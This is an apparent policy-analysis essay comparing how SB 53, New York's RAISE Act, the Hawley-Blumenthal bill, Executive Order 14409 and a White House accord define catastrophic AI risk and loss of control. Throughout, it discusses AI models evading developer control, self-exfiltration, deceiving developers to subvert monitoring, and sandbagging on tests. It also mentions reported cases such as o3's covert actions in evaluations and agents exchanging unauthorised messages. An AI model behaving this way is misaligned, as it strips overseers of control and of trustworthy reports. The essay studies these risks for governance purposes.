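California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the state. The same day, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Their bill would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day.

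New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### What lawmakers kept

American lawmakers copied the temporary threshold in Biden's order, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any other part. Romney's group, California, New York, and Hawley and Blumenthal all used it to help decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10<sup>25</sup>.

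California made the threshold permanent by defining a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whether or not it can do anything dangerous. The dangerous capabilities appear in a separate definition of "catastrophic risk", which developers must assess and manage. A developer can therefore work out before training whether the law will apply to its model, which largely solves the problem Anderljung and colleagues raised.

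California's definition also counts later fine-tuning towards the total. If a developer trains a model with 9×10<sup>25</sup> operations and later uses another 2×10<sup>25</sup> to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1×10<sup>26</sup>, and the model is covered. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check this.

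Hawley and Blumenthal were less willing to delegate. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

Neither California nor Senators Hawley and Blumenthal kept the minimum of tens of billions of parameters. The senators' definition of "artificial superintelligence" did keep the clause on easy modification, covering AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three characteristics. One is a potential capacity to modify itself in ways that could "circumvent human control or oversight". Both phrases are so close to section 3(k) that the senators' staff probably consulted it. The senators used the computing threshold, rather than this definition, to decide which developers had to take part.

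### Weapons and hacking, reworded

California's weapons item covers a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Section 3(k) concerned how much easier a model makes this for non-experts, while California's wording concerns the quality of the help, whoever receives it. It would therefore cover a model that gives such help to a professional virologist.

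A model can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. The model in the Amazon-led study arguably gave expert-level assistance with chemical weapons without substantially lowering any barrier, since people with a search engine did nearly as well.

California partly closes this gap by excluding information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This supplies the baseline that section 3(k) lacked, and it is similar to the one NTIA chose in 2024. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers coaching. A model might give a novice only information available in a library but still alert him, at the right moment, that he has skipped a step.

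The changes to the cyber item are larger. Section 3(k) covered models that enable powerful cyber attacks, whereas California's item covers a model that itself, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyber attack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A break-in where people directed the model at every stage would therefore fall outside this item, however much damage it caused. In effect, California's definition moves part of the concern about human control into the cyber item.

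The EU Code stays closer to the order. It describes a risk of large-scale, sophisticated attacks and lists automated vulnerability discovery as one way a model might contribute. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill refers to threats to critical infrastructure and to "weaponization" by foreign adversaries or terrorists, but does not name hacking. Its wording is vaguer than anything in section 3(k).

### Who evades whom

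California's third item is a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Section 3(k) left open whether the model or a person does the evading, but here it is the model. A model that forges customs papers for a smuggler would not match, because it is doing what its user wants.

The new wording also drops the requirement of deception or obfuscation, so it would cover an AI system that openly refused to give back control of a dam, or a model that copied itself to a rented server in full view of its developer. The item still covers some cases in which a person is to blame, such as a model that evades its developer's control because a user told it to break out of the developer's restrictions.

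A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Most of what researchers have called loss of control would cause far less harm than that.

California's list of incidents that developers must report also includes deception. Developers normally have 15 days to report a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against them to subvert their controls or monitoring. The behaviour is reportable only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

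This provision treats deception more carefully than any of the other American texts. It concerns what a model has done rather than what it could do, so it addresses propensity, which section 3(k) left out. The exception for staged evaluations also addresses much of the sceptics' complaint about contrived laboratory stories. For example, the provision would not have required OpenAI to report o3's covert actions in Apollo Research's tests.

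Oddly, however, the provision covers only deception of the developer. In the earlier example of an electricity company whose AI model hides a failed safety test, the company is the user, so the deception would not be reportable on this ground even if the grid were in danger. California also requires reports when loss of control causes death or bodily injury, but the law does not define "loss of control".

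It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify either. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation of hacking, so the exception for tests of deception might not apply. OpenAI might then have had to decide whether unauthorised messages between agents were "deceptive techniques" against it. Nobody died, and the public accounts do not describe anything like $1 billion in damage. The law seems to have been written for cases involving a single deceptive model or a disaster, and the attack involved neither.

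California gave the largest developers a duty that fits the attack better. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Section 3(k)'s definition also covered models before release, but Biden's order had no comparable requirement.

The New York State Senate's text of the amendment repeats California's three items word for word. This is weak evidence that New York's lawmakers reached the same view of loss of control on their own, because Governor Hochul had pressed them to bring the law closer to California's. It is better evidence that a second set of officials, and the companies that lobbied them, found California's wording acceptable. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

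The EU Code describes loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which avoids the question of who evades whom. Deception is one of several possible causes, along with self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to having goals changed. The Code asks companies to consider models' propensities as well as their capabilities. Of all these texts, it comes closest to how researchers such as Bengio and colleagues describe the problem, though it omits their condition that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

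Hawley and Blumenthal's broad definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" covers seven kinds of conduct by an AI system, including subverting shutdown mechanisms, pursuing goals its designers did not intend, and operating "beyond the scope intended". Operating beyond the intended scope matches the reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra almost exactly. The first of the seven covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French would meet the definition.

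"Scheming behavior" is defined separately as an AI system's efforts to deceive its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities. This restates the evasion criterion without its ambiguity. The other definitions are too broad, but that matters less than it would in a ban because the programme would measure how likely such incidents are. Testers could ignore trivial cases, such as a chatbot losing its ability to use French.

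The framework from Romney's group covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, so it kept the two criteria about misuse and dropped the third, on loss of control.

| Text | Weapons | Cyber attacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3(k), October 2023 | Making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to get | Automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | Evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation |
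| Romney framework, April 2024 | Biological, chemical and nuclear | Listed | Not listed |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| California's SB 53, September 2025, and New York's amended RAISE Act | Expert-level help with the same four kinds of weapon | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
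| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Weaponization by foreign adversaries or terrorists | Only through threats to critical infrastructure | Seven kinds of unintended conduct, plus deceiving designers or operators |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Not listed | A classified test | Not listed |

Later officials who addressed loss of control described the AI system as the source of the problem. This supports the loss-of-control reading of section 3(k) only weakly, because they may have rewritten the phrase because they found it unclear.

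### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it is about protecting computer systems against hackers who use AI.

Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

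The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Under Section 3, none of this can be read as authority for a mandatory licence.

Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies can decline to share a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. This is true of the agency's duty to build the test, but the order does not require developers to hand over unreleased models, so the NSA may have trouble testing one without the developer's help.

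The later order has no test for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or for deception or loss of control. Its section on crime directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which would do little against an attack that no person had ordered.

The new category is broader than the old one in one respect. Biden's definition required a large model with broad training data and many uses. Trump's order sets no such requirements, so a model with 5 billion parameters that only breaks into networks could qualify, unless the NSA's unpublished criteria exclude it.

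Under Biden, the amount of computing determined which companies had to report their red-team test results. Now a measured capability determines the model's status, but the consequence is much weaker because a developer can decline to take part.

The two administrations also seem to have viewed capable models differently. Biden's drafters used "dual-use" as a warning. Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered frontier models, where appropriate, to defend themselves. A model's ability to find security flaws can help a bank's security staff as well as its attackers.

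The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety under Biden to AI security under Trump. It gives encoding alignment with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from outside threats such as cyber attacks as an example of security. It also warns that the voluntary arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

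The change in the official definitions is clear, but it matters less in practice because Biden's agencies had already put most of their work into weapons and hacking and had done very little with the evasion criterion. The loss of the weapons criterion is a larger change.

### Politics and legal powers

The 2026 order omits some dangers, but this does not show that its drafters failed to understand them. The order responded to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and similar models, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days rather than 30. *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* (Biometric Update) describes the final version as a compromise after an internal debate. Trump had put off signing on 21 May because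 he did not want to do anything that might impede America's lead over China.

The choice of agency probably narrowed the order too, because the NSA knows a lot about hacking but has no obvious expertise in growing viruses. Biden had invoked the Defense Production Act to compel companies to report, whereas Trump did not name that law and asked for cooperation. An administration that fully understood loss of control could still have signed this order if it disliked regulation and wanted fast action on the danger in the news.

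The same caution applies to the longer definitions, which may show that their drafters understood more, or only that they had fewer reasons to leave things out. California's legislators can require companies to report incidents, so they need to define the incidents in some detail. Hawley and Blumenthal were writing a bill, and a senator risks little by including every danger anyone has mentioned. Their list of adverse incidents also includes a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets.

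### The case for a narrow test, and against a secret one

There is a good case for testing only cyber capability. A computer can check whether an exploit works, whereas the laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks and still could not rule out a large effect, and a model that is good at deception may deliberately do badly on a test of it. Hacking was also the danger with the best evidence by mid-2026. Testing for it may also catch some models that could escape control, since the skills used to break into a network also help a model get out of one.

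The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the aim as an "early look" at certain powerful models, to make the government more aware of security risks. A narrow test may be enough for that, but not for identifying dangerous models in general. A model that is mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it were excellent at designing toxins or could fool every monitor.

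Companies welcomed the order. In IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls it "an important step forward." He argues that the government has classified systems and knowledge of threats that companies lack, while the companies know how their models work. His argument is reasonable, though a company has an interest in praising a voluntary rule that replaced a mandatory draft.

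A precise threshold is much less useful if it is secret. Any developer could count its operations and compare them with Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but Ropes & Gray explains in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that a developer may not know in advance whether its model reaches a classified threshold. The law firm adds that the public will not get the usual chance to comment on the criteria, and that foreign companies may hesitate to submit their models to an American intelligence agency.

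Hickok (2026) argues more fully against secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), and offers outside researchers no way to check how consistently officials apply the threshold. She also gives the best reason for secrecy, which is that adversaries could use a public benchmark to work out which exploits the government can detect.

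That reason justifies hiding the test questions. It is a much weaker reason to hide which kinds of capability count, or roughly how capable a model must be, because publishing those criteria would not reveal the questions.

Another worry is that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would allow some outside checking without publishing the benchmark. The centres depend on the government for money rather than on AI companies, so they might be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

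Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was already suing to overturn a Defense Department decision to label it a supply chain risk.

### "Controllable" systems and a suspended model

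Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

The memorandum's "controllable" standard resembles the evasion criterion in Biden's order, but it covers only systems the government uses, so a company could sell an uncontrollable model to everyone else without breaching it. Biden's criterion was meant to identify dangerous models whoever owned them. "Controllable" also may not refer mainly to AI that escapes control. A general might call a system uncontrollable because its manufacturer could restrict how the army used it. Still, "steerable" and "controllable" suggest that somebody in the administration had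 thought about systems that do not follow instructions.

By early July, the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service briefly mentions this as an approach for Congress to compare with the voluntary one in the order. The suspension suggests that officials were willing to use compulsion when they were worried enough about hacking. It also makes the framework look less voluntary, because a company that has seen a rival forced to suspend access to a model may hesitate to decline an invitation from the NSA.

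### After the August deadline

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House to discuss the rules for frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

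Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. She argues that this favours the big companies, which is plausible, because a firm that knows how the government will assess its model can prepare, while others may not find out until their release plans are public.

A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that members of Congress need to see it while they draft their own rules for frontier AI (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and wrote that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers. The unpublished text could contain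 tests of weapons or deception, but the order did not instruct the agencies to include any.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.

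This brought back the weapons criterion, except for nuclear and radiological weapons, and something close to the loss-of-control criterion. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord also uses the language of alignment. The shift from safety to security had therefore partly reversed within four months, and the most likely explanation is the Hugging Face attack in July. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023 had a similar status.

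The same day, Trump told the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and ordered officials to draft a legal definition of the new term within 60 days, by 28 November. His usage covers all AI, including the chatbot that helps people find government services, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses "artificial superintelligence" for a rare and dangerous kind of AI that could circumvent human control. A legal definition as broad as Trump's usage could not distinguish models that threaten human control from other AI.

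On 4 October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due at the start of February 2027. Meanwhile, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which according to Crowell & Moring includes many of the accord's principles, such as outside evaluation.

On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire auditors, and announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment, so that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

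That phrase is the closest match to the evasion criterion in the Trump administration's published texts. As in California's law, it covers the model's own actions, even if nobody told it to take them. But the commitment is about access, so a model that falsified a safety report on systems it was allowed to use might not violate it, although one that broke into another company's servers plainly would.
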